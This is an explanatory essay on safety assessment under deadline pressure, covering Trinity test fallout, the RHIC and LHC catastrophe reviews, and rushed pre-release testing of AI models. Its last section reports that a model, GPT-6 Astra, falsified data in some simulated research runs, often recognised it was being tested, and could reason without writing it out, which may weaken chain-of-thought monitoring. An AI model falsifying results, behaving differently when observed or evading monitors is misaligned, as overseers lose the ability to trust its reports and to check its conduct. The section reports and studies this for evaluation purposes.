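Hirschfelder and his colleague John Magee disagreed. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that collects declassified records, they warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force an evacuation. They estimated that a person there might receive about 22 roentgens, the unit then used for radiation exposure, in the hours after the explosion. The laboratory normally limited its own workers to 0.1 roentgens a day. Hirschfelder later said very few people had believed them. According to the CDC, calculations finished shortly before 23 June also predicted more widespread fallout than the planners had assumed.

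Within days of those calculations, about three weeks before the test, Oppenheimer wrote that "no community will be exposed to lethal or serious doses of radiation", even on the most extreme assumptions. He had some medical support for this. Hempelmann and his deputy, James Nolan, thought serious injury in the towns less likely than Hirschfelder and Magee did, although both doctors accepted that an evacuation might be necessary. Oppenheimer went further and wrote that in his opinion nobody outside the area under the project's control would be measurably exposed at all, but this turned out to be wrong.

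Nolan took the safety plan to Groves in Tennessee and years later described the meeting to the journalist Lansing Lamont. Groves read the plan, sniffed, and asked, "are you a Hearst propagandist?" (Hearst owned a chain of sensational newspapers.) Nolan thought he was genuinely angry, presumably because an evacuation would attract reporters. Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, eventually won him over, helped by the prospect of lawsuits. Groves's first questions at a briefing in April had been about legal matters, and he wanted measurements that the Army could use against false claims. He refused to warn the ranchers in advance.

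The doctors then had to decide how much radiation would justify moving people. On 10 July Oppenheimer approved a plan to evacuate if the total dose seemed likely to reach 60 to 100 roentgens. Four days later, Warren and Hempelmann set a limit of 75 roentgens over two weeks and an upper safe rate of 15 roentgens an hour at the peak. The laboratory's ordinary limit allowed 1.4 roentgens over two weeks, so they were prepared to let the public receive more than fifty times as much as their own staff normally could. The public had not agreed to any exposure and did not know there would be any. The doctors accepted this limit partly because they were trying to prevent radiation sickness, and their field had not yet given much thought to cancers that might appear decades later. They also planned to measure only radiation from outside the body, not what people might breathe in or swallow.

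The practical preparations were fairly elaborate. The evacuation detachment had 144 soldiers (as many as 160 in some accounts), 140 vehicles, 500 gallons of drinking water, and food and shelter for 450 people for two days. Intelligence agents mapped everyone they could find within 40 miles. The Army had a press release ready that would blame the evacuation on exploding gas shells, and monitors with radiation meters waited in nearby towns. But Hempelmann remembered "feverish activity" once the date was fixed, as his group tried to make its plan work for any wind they might get that day. If they had been free to choose the date, they could have waited for a wind that suited the plan.

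Some of the country's best theorists had by then considered atmospheric ignition on and off for three years, although it was impossible with this bomb. Fallout was certain if the bomb worked, but the project studied it for only about six months and did most of the serious planning in the last few weeks. The Potsdam deadline explains why the planners could not postpone the test once they understood the danger better, but not why the project began studying fallout so late.

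### The night of the test

The organisers had chosen 4:00 in the morning for the explosion because most people nearby would be asleep. That night brought rain and lightning, while the chemist Donald Hornig sat alone with the bomb at the top of its 100-foot steel tower. The tower was earthed, so the rain was a greater danger than the lightning. Carr describes the dilemma as a conflict between politics, security and safety. Firing on time in the storm would have heavily contaminated the surrounding country. Postponing to another day would have sent Truman into the conference without knowing whether he had a bomb. The remaining option was to wait a few hours for the storm to pass, but more people would then be awake to see the explosion.

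Groves was furious with Hubbard, the meteorologist, and, according to the Nuclear Museum, threatened to hang him if the weather was unsuitable. Groves and Oppenheimer kept going outside to look at the sky. In his final forecast, at about 4:45, Hubbard said conditions at 5:30 would be "possible but not ideal". The CDC says the rain stopped at 4:00, but Groves remembered light rain, cloud and very few stars, with little improvement as the test approached. The wind did seem to be blowing the right way. Shortly before 5:00 Groves and Oppenheimer gave the go-ahead, and the bomb went off at about 5:30.

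Carr concludes that they sacrificed security to safety and to the demands of international politics. This is true of the hour they chose, since an explosion at 5:30 was bound to have more witnesses than one at 4:00, and people saw the flash across New Mexico and beyond. But they delayed the test by only an hour and a half, when the forecast had called for two or three days. They also compromised secrecy only in changing the hour, since the residents still had no warning. The doctors had agreed what level of radiation would trigger an evacuation afterwards, but nobody seems to have agreed beforehand what weather would force a postponement to another day, and Groves had made it very hard to change the date.

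The scientists also lost some of their data because of the poor weather. Two B-29 bombers were supposed to drop instruments near the explosion, but Oppenheimer told the physicists on board not to fly over the site because it was too dangerous.

### Where the fallout landed

Because the bomb stood on a low tower, its fireball touched the ground and drew up hundreds of tons of soil, which became radioactive dust. For the first half-hour nobody was sure where the cloud was heading. The surface wind suggested it would go north-west, but the cloud split into layers that drifted in different directions, and the highest part went north-east. Its fallout contaminated a strip about 100 miles long and 30 miles wide. Monitors on the road near Bingham, a hamlet about 20 miles from the explosion, soon found radiation close to the evacuation limit. In a nearby ravine, which they named Hot Canyon, they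 found radiation above the limit.

| Limit or measurement | Roentgens |
|---|---|
| Normal limit for Los Alamos workers | 0.1 a day |
| Advised limit for people working at the test | 5 in one exposure |
| Limit for the public | 75 over two weeks |
| Highest rate considered safe for the public | 15 an hour |
| Peak reading at Bingham, 8:49 a.m. | 3.3 an hour |
| Four miles east of Bingham, 8:49 a.m. | 6.5 an hour |
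| Hot Canyon, 8:30 a.m. | About 20 an hour |
| Estimated dose at the Ratliff ranch | 47 over two weeks |

Joseph Hoffman, who led the monitors and was the only person who could order an evacuation, did not order one. He estimated that total doses east of Bingham would reach 90 per cent of the limit, but he believed nobody lived where the readings were highest.

He was mistaken. On 17 July two of the project's doctors, puzzled by the figures from Hot Canyon, drove out and found an adobe house about a mile away, hidden from the road, where an elderly couple, the Ratliffs, lived with their young grandson. The Army's survey had missed both the house and a second ranch nearby. Radiation at the house had fallen by then, and the doctors decided not to move the family. The family's estimated dose was below the special limit set for the test but more than thirty times the laboratory's ordinary limit.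 The estimate also left out anything they swallowed, although rain on the evening after the test had washed some of the fallout into their drinking water.

The monitoring failed in other ways. Teams that followed the cloud drove out of radio range, so officials at the base camp were telling Washington that the danger was fading while monitors further north were still finding fallout. Monitor Arthur Breslow drove through a valley full of radioactive dust to reach a working radio. He had forgotten his respirator and breathed through a slice of bread. The Army dismissed the evacuation detachment at 1:00 p.m. Later that afternoon the recording meter in the town of Carrizozo went off its scale, and officials had to consider an evacuation after all. The radiation level there proved low and soon fell.

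No resident showed an obvious injury. The Ratliffs' dogs developed raw, bleeding feet, and cattle on the high ground to the north-east lost hair and suffered skin burns. The government bought 75 of the cattle. Over the next two years, medical staff and intelligence agents visited the Ratliffs at least seven times on various pretexts to see how they looked, and hid the real reason from them even after the bomb was public knowledge. Hempelmann later said that a few people had probably received too much radiation but that this could not be proved, "so we just assumed we got away with it".

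OSTI's *Safety and the Trinity Test*, a US Department of Energy history, records Stafford Warren's official assessment after the test, an assessment that was needed a year earlier, when the site was chosen. Warren told Groves that no house his staff had checked had received a dangerous amount of radiation, but that the dust had been a very serious potential hazard over a band almost 90 miles long. He thought the site too small for another explosion of that size unless the circumstances were exceptional, and wanted any future site to have no one living within at least 150 miles. The nearest homes to Trinity were about 20 miles away, or 12 by the CDC's figures.

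Warren was blunter in private. He wrote to Nolan on 22 July, in a letter quoted by the National Security Archive, "Boy what a narrow escape". He believed that many people would have died if they had fired in a steady wind, as they had once planned. Decades later, Hempelmann explained that they had been "just damn lucky". Warren's view complicates any attempt to blame the deadline for the fallout, because the shifting winds of 16 July may have spread the debris more thinly than the settled weather the planners would have preferred. But the deadline did make them fire in conditions they had reason to think were worse, and nobody involved could have known that the wind might help.

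### Later research and compensation

The government did not study the contamination systematically until 1948, when researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, surveyed about 1,130 square miles. They found no significant immediate danger outside the crater area but thought it rash to rule out harm that might take years to appear. Later surveys found plutonium in the soil 88 miles from the site. Most of the survey reports were unclassified, but very few people could get them.

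Estimates of the health effects remain rough because nobody measured what residents ate, drank and inhaled in 1945. In 2020 the National Cancer Institute tried to reconstruct the doses. According to the National Security Archive's summary, five counties probably account for more than 70 per cent of the extra cancers. Thyroid cancer was the most likely result, because the thyroid gland concentrates radioactive iodine. The researchers attributed 9.7 per cent of thyroid cancers among New Mexico's 1945 population to the fallout, but only 0.3 per cent of all cancers. They warned that the uncertainties were too large to give a firm count of cases.

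In 1990 Congress created a compensation scheme for people harmed by nuclear testing, but it left out those who lived downwind of Trinity. A later study found more fallout in 28 of New Mexico's 33 counties than in some counties elsewhere that the scheme covered. The Senate passed a bill to include New Mexico, but in July 2024 the Speaker of the House was still blocking it. Congress extended the scheme to the state in July 2025, with payments of $100,000 for eligible residents who had developed certain cancers.

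## Safety reviews of the RHIC and LHC colliders

RHIC strips gold atoms of their electrons and sends the bare nuclei around a 2.4-mile ring in both directions until they collide. The collisions are hot enough to break protons and neutrons into the quarks and gluons inside them, recreating the state of matter just after the Big Bang. In March 1999, while Brookhaven was preparing the machine, *Scientific American* published an article about it, and worried readers wrote to ask whether it might make a black hole.

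The magazine asked the physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize, to reply. In the July issue, he dismissed the risk of black holes but added, unprompted, that RHIC might conceivably produce strangelets. He compared the worst case to ice-nine, a substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes the world's oceans. He thought this implausible, but reporters soon began calling, and on 18 July the *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". This account comes from Johnson (2016), *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, a law professor's study of risky government research.

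### Two papers on RHIC in the autumn of 1999

John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, asked four physicists to collect the arguments about every disaster scenario in one report. They were Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek, who had himself publicised one of the dangers they were assessing. They finished by the end of September, about three months after his letter appeared.

In the revised version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues conclude that well-established physics firmly excludes every scenario and that there is "no reason to delay" the machine. They calculated that gravity in a collision would be at least 10²² times weaker than the nuclear force, far too weak to make a black hole. They also considered whether a collision might tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy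 everything. They found reassurance in cosmic rays, which have already produced about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would add only about 2 × 10¹¹.

Most of the report dealt with strangelets, which are tiny pieces of strange matter. They would be dangerous only if strange matter were stable in bulk, a collision could produce a strangelet, and the strangelet lasted long enough to grow and had a negative charge, because ordinary nuclei repel anything positive. The panel thought all of this unlikely, and knew of no plausible reason to expect either the negative charge or the production of strangelets at RHIC. It also cited the Moon's survival under cosmic rays.

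The work was less hurried than the three months suggest, because Piet Hut and Martin Rees had already done the calculation about empty space in 1983, prompted by the proposal to build RHIC. But nobody had studied the consequences of a strangelet in detail before 1999. The panel pointed out that people could have asked about strangelets before earlier heavy-ion experiments at Brookhaven and CERN, which it considered more likely than RHIC to produce one.

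In October, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz published a separate paper from CERN. They reasoned that if cosmic rays colliding in space made dangerous strangelets, new stars would sweep some of them up and explode. Astronomers see only a few stars explode per galaxy in a thousand years, so they concluded that the risk at RHIC had to be tiny and declared it safe to run the collider for 500 million years.

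Each group found a weakness in the other's argument. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before it could do harm, whereas one made in RHIC's head-on collisions might be almost at rest and survive. The CERN physicists showed that, under the most pessimistic assumptions of this kind, the Moon's survival does not prove that RHIC is safe. The Brookhaven panel later acknowledged that the CERN argument fails if strangelets last longer than about a ten-millionth of a second but decay before a star can form around them. Both groups still agreed that RHIC was safe. In December, the Harvard physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson wrote in *Nature* that the question was fair and that the two papers had answered it decisively. RHIC's first collisions took place in June 2000.

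### Kent on acceptable risk

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, made the most detailed criticism. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he asked whether the evidence from the Moon and the stars was reassuring enough by itself, as both groups had at first implied. He did not claim that RHIC was dangerous, and he allowed that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right.

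That evidence gives an upper limit on the risk rather than an estimate of it. Suppose each collision has a probability *p* of making a dangerous strangelet, and the Moon has undergone *N* comparable collisions in which a strangelet would have survived. If *N* × *p* were much larger than one, the Moon would almost certainly be gone, so *p* is probably no larger than about 1/*N*. RHIC planned *n* = 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years, which gives:

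Risk over RHIC's lifetime ≤ *n*/*N*

The value of *N* depends on which natural collisions count as comparable. The panel preferred to count collisions of iron nuclei, which are common in cosmic rays, and to include collisions at energies well below RHIC's. A sceptic could insist on counting only collisions of gold nuclei, which are far rarer in cosmic rays, at RHIC's full energy. Kent multiplied each limit by the world's population, then six billion, to get the largest expected number of deaths it allowed.

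| Evidence counted | Upper limit on risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron collisions at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | About 0.1 |
| Moon: iron collisions at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon: gold hitting iron at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon: gold hitting iron at RHIC's energy | No useful limit | – |
| CERN's argument from exploding stars | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |

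These are the panel's revised figures for the Moon. In the first version, the panel's limits were ten times weaker, and it described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent suspected that the panel was confused, since nobody would try to reassure the public with such a number. The CERN paper's figure of 500 million years was also a mistake. If the risk were as high as the paper's limit allowed, a collider that ran for that long would quite probably destroy the Earth.

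Kent thought that Brookhaven would never have been allowed to run an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. By the usual principles of risk analysis, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as a certainty of killing the same expected number of people. He compared the limits with British rules on nuclear waste, which deemed unacceptable a risk of more than one in a million per year of killing a handful of people. Scaling that rule up to the whole population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or 10⁻²² if future generations' lives count too.

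De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the risk by the number of people on Earth. Others at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from a giant impact, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent knew thoughtful people who found this reasonable, but he did not see why one danger should excuse adding another that was easily avoidable. He took more seriously the objection that he had left out the benefits of the research. He wrote that a cost-benefit argument might justify running RHIC, but it could not support the laboratories' claim that the risk was negligible.

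The Brookhaven panel gave Kent much of what he wanted. In May 2000, after corresponding with him, they removed the reassuring descriptions and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. They also put more weight on theory, writing that the evidence from cosmic rays was not central to their case. They argued that dangerous strangelets would not become more likely if that evidence failed. This is a good reply on the physics, and Kent did not try to refute it. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) listed further ways around the empirical limits and said that none of them affected the theoretical arguments.

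Kent's complaint about the decision is harder to answer. As he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version of the panel's paper. The panel answered the criticism in a corrected version only weeks before the first collisions, but apparently nobody reconsidered the authorisation. Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again or to tell the press that the case had changed, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original.

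Kent's own limits would be very hard to meet, because the chance of a mistake somewhere in a complicated argument is far greater than one in 10¹⁵. He suggested reducing the risk through more theoretical work and a cautious set of first experiments to test the new physics before full operation. These steps would have delayed Brookhaven somewhat, with very few other drawbacks.

### Changing arguments for the LHC

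The LHC was designed to collide protons at 14 trillion electron volts (TeV), far more than any earlier machine. In 1999, the RHIC panel had said that an accelerator powerful enough to make a black hole was unrealistic for the foreseeable future. Two years later, several theorists, including Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, calculated that if space has hidden extra dimensions, the LHC might make a black hole every second.

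Johnson's earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), traces what CERN did next. By June 2002, CERN's director-general had commissioned a study of the LHC's heavy-ion collisions from six physicists, only one of whom worked at CERN. In 2003 they reported that any black holes would be harmless because they would evaporate almost instantly by giving off Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974 but nobody had observed. In 2004 William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, co-wrote a paper that called the existence of this radiation an open question. He later told the *New York Times* that people using his paper against the LHC had missed the point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

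In 2007, as the LHC neared completion and the public asked more questions, CERN's management set up the LHC Safety Assessment Group. All five members came from CERN's theory division. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, worked with Giddings on a long paper that assumed the worst case, in which black holes do not evaporate. They found that in some versions of the theory a black hole would need billions of years to become dangerous, but in a universe with one extra dimension it might consume the Earth in as little as 300,000 years.

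To rule out that possibility, Giddings and Mangano again turned to cosmic rays, and met the same problem the RHIC panel had with the Moon. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might stay inside it. So they looked for stars dense enough to stop a fast-moving black hole, and found eight white dwarfs with the right mass, age and magnetic field. Since those stars still exist, they concluded that there was no risk "of any significance".

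Successive CERN reviews stated the conclusion of Giddings and Mangano's paper more strongly, although the physics had not changed. The Safety Assessment Group, relying mainly on the paper, reported "no conceivable danger". In May 2008 a panel from CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which included the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, reviewed both documents and wrote that they excluded "any possibility" of danger from black holes. The panel also cited the Sun as evidence, although Giddings and Mangano had explained that ordinary stars could not provide that evidence.

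CERN published the papers in June 2008. In August Rainer Plaga, a German astrophysicist, posted a courteous critique arguing that some risk remained. He used a different model of black holes, by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, and questioned an assumption about how small a black hole could be. He asked CERN to raise the collider's energy in steps, not to abandon the machine. Giddings and Mangano replied within 19 days, just before the planned start. They accused him of applying a formula inconsistently but did not address his point about size. By late 2009, when *The Black Hole Case* appeared, CERN had still not answered that point.

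| Document | Date | Time from start-up |
|---|---|---|
| RHIC panel's report | September 1999 | About 8 months before |
| CERN's paper on RHIC | October 1999 | About 8 months before |
| RHIC panel's revised report | May 2000 | A few weeks before |
| Kent's critique of the RHIC papers | September 2000 | 3 months after |
| First LHC safety report | 2003 | About 5 years before |
| LHC Safety Assessment Group's report, with Giddings and Mangano's paper | June 2008 | Less than 3 months before |
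| Plaga's critique | August 2008 | 1 month before |

Start-up here means the first collisions at RHIC, in June 2000, and the first beam at the LHC, on 10 September 2008. The LHC had a safety report five years before start-up, a much longer lead than RHIC had, but CERN published the report that replaced it less than three months before start-up, which limited the time outsiders had to examine it.

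Johnson sees a pattern of retreat, in which physicists offered each argument with complete confidence and dropped it when somebody found a weakness. His history is accurate, but the last step can also count in CERN's favour. Giddings and Mangano stopped relying on the assumption that black holes evaporate, even though most physicists still believed it and Unruh himself had written in 2007 that the effect was almost certainly real. Their case therefore holds even if Hawking was wrong. The record does, however, undermine the certainty with which CERN presented each version.

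### The lawsuits

Walter Wagner, who had written one of the letters that *Scientific American* printed in 1999, also sued the US Department of Energy over RHIC. Kimball Hansen, a retired astronomer, supported him with an affidavit in which he called the argument from exploding stars "wholly faulty". RHIC started operating despite the lawsuit.

In 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt American participation in the LHC until the government had written an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she dismissed the case because American funding and involvement did not give her court jurisdiction. A Swiss court dismissed another case because a treaty gives CERN immunity there. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a halt, sending a short email that gave no reasons.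 A German suit to make the government use its CERN membership to oppose full-power operation had also failed, but in early 2009 the plaintiffs' appeal to the Federal Constitutional Court was still pending.

The American and Swiss courts never ruled on whether the collider was safe, and other public bodies could not easily have intervened, so the power to refuse stayed with the organisations that wanted to go ahead. According to Johnson, Congress let the Department of Energy regulate most of its own research, which meant that Brookhaven answered for RHIC's safety to the department that funded it.

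### Whether anyone was racing

Colliders did have competitors. On 10 February 2000, four months before RHIC's first collisions, CERN announced that its heavy-ion experiments had found evidence of a new state of matter, in which quarks move freely. RHIC's original purpose was to create that state, so Brookhaven had some reason to feel overtaken. But more than four months before the announcement, Brookhaven's panel had already found no reason for delay, so the announcement cannot have influenced its advice.

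CERN physicists published a paper that helped Brookhaven to start RHIC, although a long safety investigation there would have benefited CERN if it had been racing Brookhaven as the bomb's builders believed they were racing Germany. Johnson suggests that they did so because CERN planned similar collisions at the LHC, and a delay at RHIC might have harmed CERN's plans too. Each laboratory had an interest in the other being allowed to proceed. The CERN physicists were more cautious about their own laboratory. Kent notes that they considered the equivalent risk limits for the LHC's heavy-ion experiment inadequate and recommended further study.

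The LHC had a more obvious competitor in the Tevatron, a collider at Fermilab near Chicago. The Tevatron had about a seventh of the LHC's design energy, but it was already running and had a chance of finding the Higgs boson, the particle physicists most wanted to discover. This gave CERN a reason to avoid delay before September 2008, but the timing of the safety reviews fits other causes better. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson describes laboratories commissioning safety arguments when the media took an interest and publishing them in time for the start-up schedule, and he does not trace the reviews to fear of being beaten by Fermilab.

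The Superconducting Supercollider in Texas, designed for 40 TeV, was the only machine that could have exceeded the LHC's energy. Congress cancelled it in October 1993 after spending $2 billion. People lost their jobs, universities cut back on hiring, and ten years later graduate students were still avoiding the field. Its supporters blamed the cancellation partly on rivalry with Fermilab and on physicists in other fields who had opposed it publicly, hoping to get the money. The cancellation left particle physicists with more to fear from a legislature than from another laboratory, and Johnson thinks it taught them to stick together and stay ahead of political threats.

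### Pressures without a rival

With no competitor, Brookhaven and CERN could in theory have been as cautious as the danger warranted, but they had other reasons to press ahead. By the time anyone asked about safety, governments had paid for the machines (the LHC alone cost around £4.4 billion) and physicists had planned years of work around them. Jaffe told a student newspaper in August 1999, while the RHIC panel was at work, that the safety question was absurd but that ignoring it would have damaged the laboratory's reputation too much. He also worried that appointing a panel made the fear look legitimate. He deserves credit for his frankness, but he had formed a view before the panel reported.

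Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, observed in his 2004 book *Catastrophe* that every member of the RHIC safety panel either planned to take part in the collider's experiments or wanted the results for his own theoretical work. He argued that career concerns can affect scientists' judgement where the science is uncertain, and that scientists can be overconfident like anyone else. He also questioned whether the public gained enough from the research to justify even a slight risk of catastrophe. He saw a strong case for ending RHIC's subsidy if it mainly satisfied physicists' curiosity.

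Johnson extends this to whole institutions. Only a small group of specialists could check Giddings and Mangano's calculations, and he thinks many of them might have harmed their careers by contradicting CERN. Because judges cannot settle the physics, he proposes that they examine the people and organisations behind it. Investigators of the *Columbia* space shuttle disaster did this when they blamed NASA's culture as much as the piece of foam that struck the shuttle. Johnson doubts that the LHC would cause a disaster and takes no position on whether a court should have stopped it.

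He also borrows an argument from the Oxford researchers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who point out that a risk estimate is only as good as the reasoning behind it:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

If experts put the risk at one in a billion, the second half of the sum can easily be larger than the first, because arguments that look sound fail much more often than one time in a billion. The three researchers cite studies of a life-sciences database showing that journals retract more than 6 in every 100,000 papers. But a flawed proof of safety does not make a machine dangerous, as the RHIC panel had already pointed out about cosmic rays. The total risk would be worrying only if disaster were reasonably likely when the argument fails, and none of the critics showed that.

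Physicists mostly treated the charge of bias as a public relations problem. In August 2008 John Ellis, a member of the LHC Safety Assessment Group, gave a talk at CERN to give colleagues what he called ammunition. He described some critics as "nuts", found Posner "really worrying", and said he was more concerned about whether the LHC was safe from humanity than about the reverse. Ellis said the best answer was to get the machine working, and that within a few weeks everyone would know his group had been right. But by Giddings and Mangano's figures, a dangerous black hole might grow unnoticed for thousands of years, so a first month without incident would be almost no evidence that the LHC was safe.

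Still, the profession was less closed than Posner and Johnson suggest. Kent, Plaga and Unruh were all physicists, and Kent thanked CERN for supporting him financially while he wrote his critique. Anyone could read the safety papers online before the machines started, whereas the 1946 report on atmospheric ignition stayed secret for decades. Outsiders found mistakes, and the RHIC panel corrected its own. Self-interest shows more clearly in how the laboratories handled the results. For example, the wording grew stronger at each level of CERN, and Brookhaven failed to publicise its panel's revision.

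Brookhaven's original safety review of RHIC covered ten years of mainly gold collisions. By 2015 the collider was in its fifteenth year, had also collided copper and uranium, and could produce many times more collisions than its designers had planned. Johnson reports that the laboratory carried out no new safety assessment. When he asked in 2014, Brookhaven replied that earlier collisions had caused no problem, although even RHIC's defenders had accepted that a strangelet might take years to have any visible effect. No competitor was pressing the laboratory to skip another review, but the press had stopped asking about the risk.

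### What a year's delay cost

On 19 September 2008, nine days after the first beam and before any collisions, an electrical connection between two of the LHC's magnets failed. The resulting arc punctured the vessel holding the liquid helium that cooled them. The helium escaped with enough force to tear part of the machine from its anchors in the concrete floor. Repairs took more than a year, and the first collisions came in November 2009. CERN then limited the energy to 7 TeV, half the LHC's design energy, so it could begin collecting data.

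The delay cost CERN a good deal of money, and its physicists lost more than a year of results. It also gave the Tevatron longer to look for the Higgs boson. That competition may have influenced CERN's decision to start at half energy, but the thousands of scientists waiting for data would explain it just as well. CERN was weighing the risk of breaking the machine again, not danger to the public, and it chose a long repair and a lower energy while its closest competitor was still running.

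The Tevatron closed in September 2011 without finding the Higgs boson, and CERN announced the discovery in July 2012, from collisions at little more than half the LHC's design energy. Nobody could have been sure of that outcome in 2008, when the Tevatron still had a real chance of finding the particle first. If CERN had lost that race, it would have missed the credit for the discovery, but the LHC would still have reached energies that no other collider could. Giving independent reviewers another six months would have cost less than the accident did, although a delay to investigate whether the LHC could destroy the world might have alarmed the governments paying for it more than a broken magnet did.

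The accident also led to much of what CERN's critics had wanted. CERN started the machine at half energy and raised the energy in stages over several years, much as Plaga had proposed, though for engineering reasons. Outsiders had about seventeen months, instead of a few, to study the safety papers before the first collisions. In early 2009 Casadio and Harms, whose model Plaga had relied on, argued in a paper with Sergio Fabi that black holes at the LHC could not grow catastrophically. On the original schedule, their paper would probably have appeared after collisions began.

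## Safety testing time before AI model releases

The physicists who judged RHIC safe published their report about eight months before the collider started. OpenAI published the equivalent report for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. Outside critics had no chance to find mistakes before the release, so how careful the assessment was depended on what OpenAI's staff and a few outside testers could do by then.

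A developer first runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities, such as troubleshooting a virology experiment or breaking into well-defended software. It also lets some outside organisations test the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, these included METR, a non-profit that measures how much work models can do unaided; the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body; and Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage. The developer then reports the results in a system card, also known as a model card. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), an internal committee made a recommendation based on a longer, unpublished report, and OpenAI then made the decision itself.

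### Reports of rushed testing in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that some of the company's safety team had felt pressure to speed through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date, and the company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, according to three people who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* puts the reported length of the tests at one week.

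Lindsey Held, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said that the testing had been thorough. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*, a member of the testing team supported her but admitted that the schedule had been tight. The two sides therefore agreed that the tests were hurried, but not on whether this had made them worse.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a broader reduction in testing time at OpenAI. Its eight sources, who were staff or outside testers, now had "just days" for work that had once taken several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasts the six months testers had for GPT-4 in 2023 with periods sometimes shorter than a week. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI's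 spokesperson referred it to the company's updated safety framework.

Eight sources are a fair number for such a claim, and it is more credible because some of them worked outside the company. But readers can't identify them, and the two periods may not cover the same work. The six months could include every kind of test on several versions of GPT-4, while the few days could be the time one tester had with a nearly finished model. The reports make it likely that OpenAI shortened its testing, but they don't establish by how much.

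The release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is better documented because its dates are public. Google launched the model in late March 2025, describing it as its most capable yet. Two weeks later, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that it still had no model card. Google had called the release experimental but had already offered the model to all its free users. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a campaign group, the first safety report came almost a month after the public got access. On 28 April Google added a mention of outside testers but did not name them.

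Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its public commitments was "inaccurate", and promised a fuller report (*Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*). That report seems to have appeared in late June. When British lawmakers complained in August, Google replied that AISI and other outside organisations had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025).

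The missing model card doesn't show that Google skipped tests, since it may have finished all its testing before the launch and been slow to write it up. The documents do show a failure of openness, because people were using the model for weeks before outsiders could examine the case for its safety. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that OpenAI similarly launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025 before publishing the safety report.

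### How long outside testers had by 2026

For more recent models, developers and named testers have themselves published some of the access times. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) collects several. Outside testers had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Later that year, Apollo and AISI had a week or less with its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

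Charnock and colleagues write that in three weeks or less, testers can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, build the software that lets a model show its full ability, or repeat a test that went wrong. A short window therefore makes them more likely to miss a dangerous capability.

Apollo had even less time with Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo had three days with a near-final version. On two of those days, it could run large numbers of tests and read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra either way, because the testing window was short and Astra often recognised that it was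 being tested. At the highest effort setting, Astra showed this awareness in its reasoning in about half the samples.

AISI also reported that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its work on Astra. It was studying whether people could supervise the model by reading its chain of thought. It found that Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes without writing out any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supervisor has less to read when a model can do more without written reasoning. The obvious next step was to test whether Astra could use this ability to avoid detection during a task, but OpenAI released the model before AISI had completed those tests.

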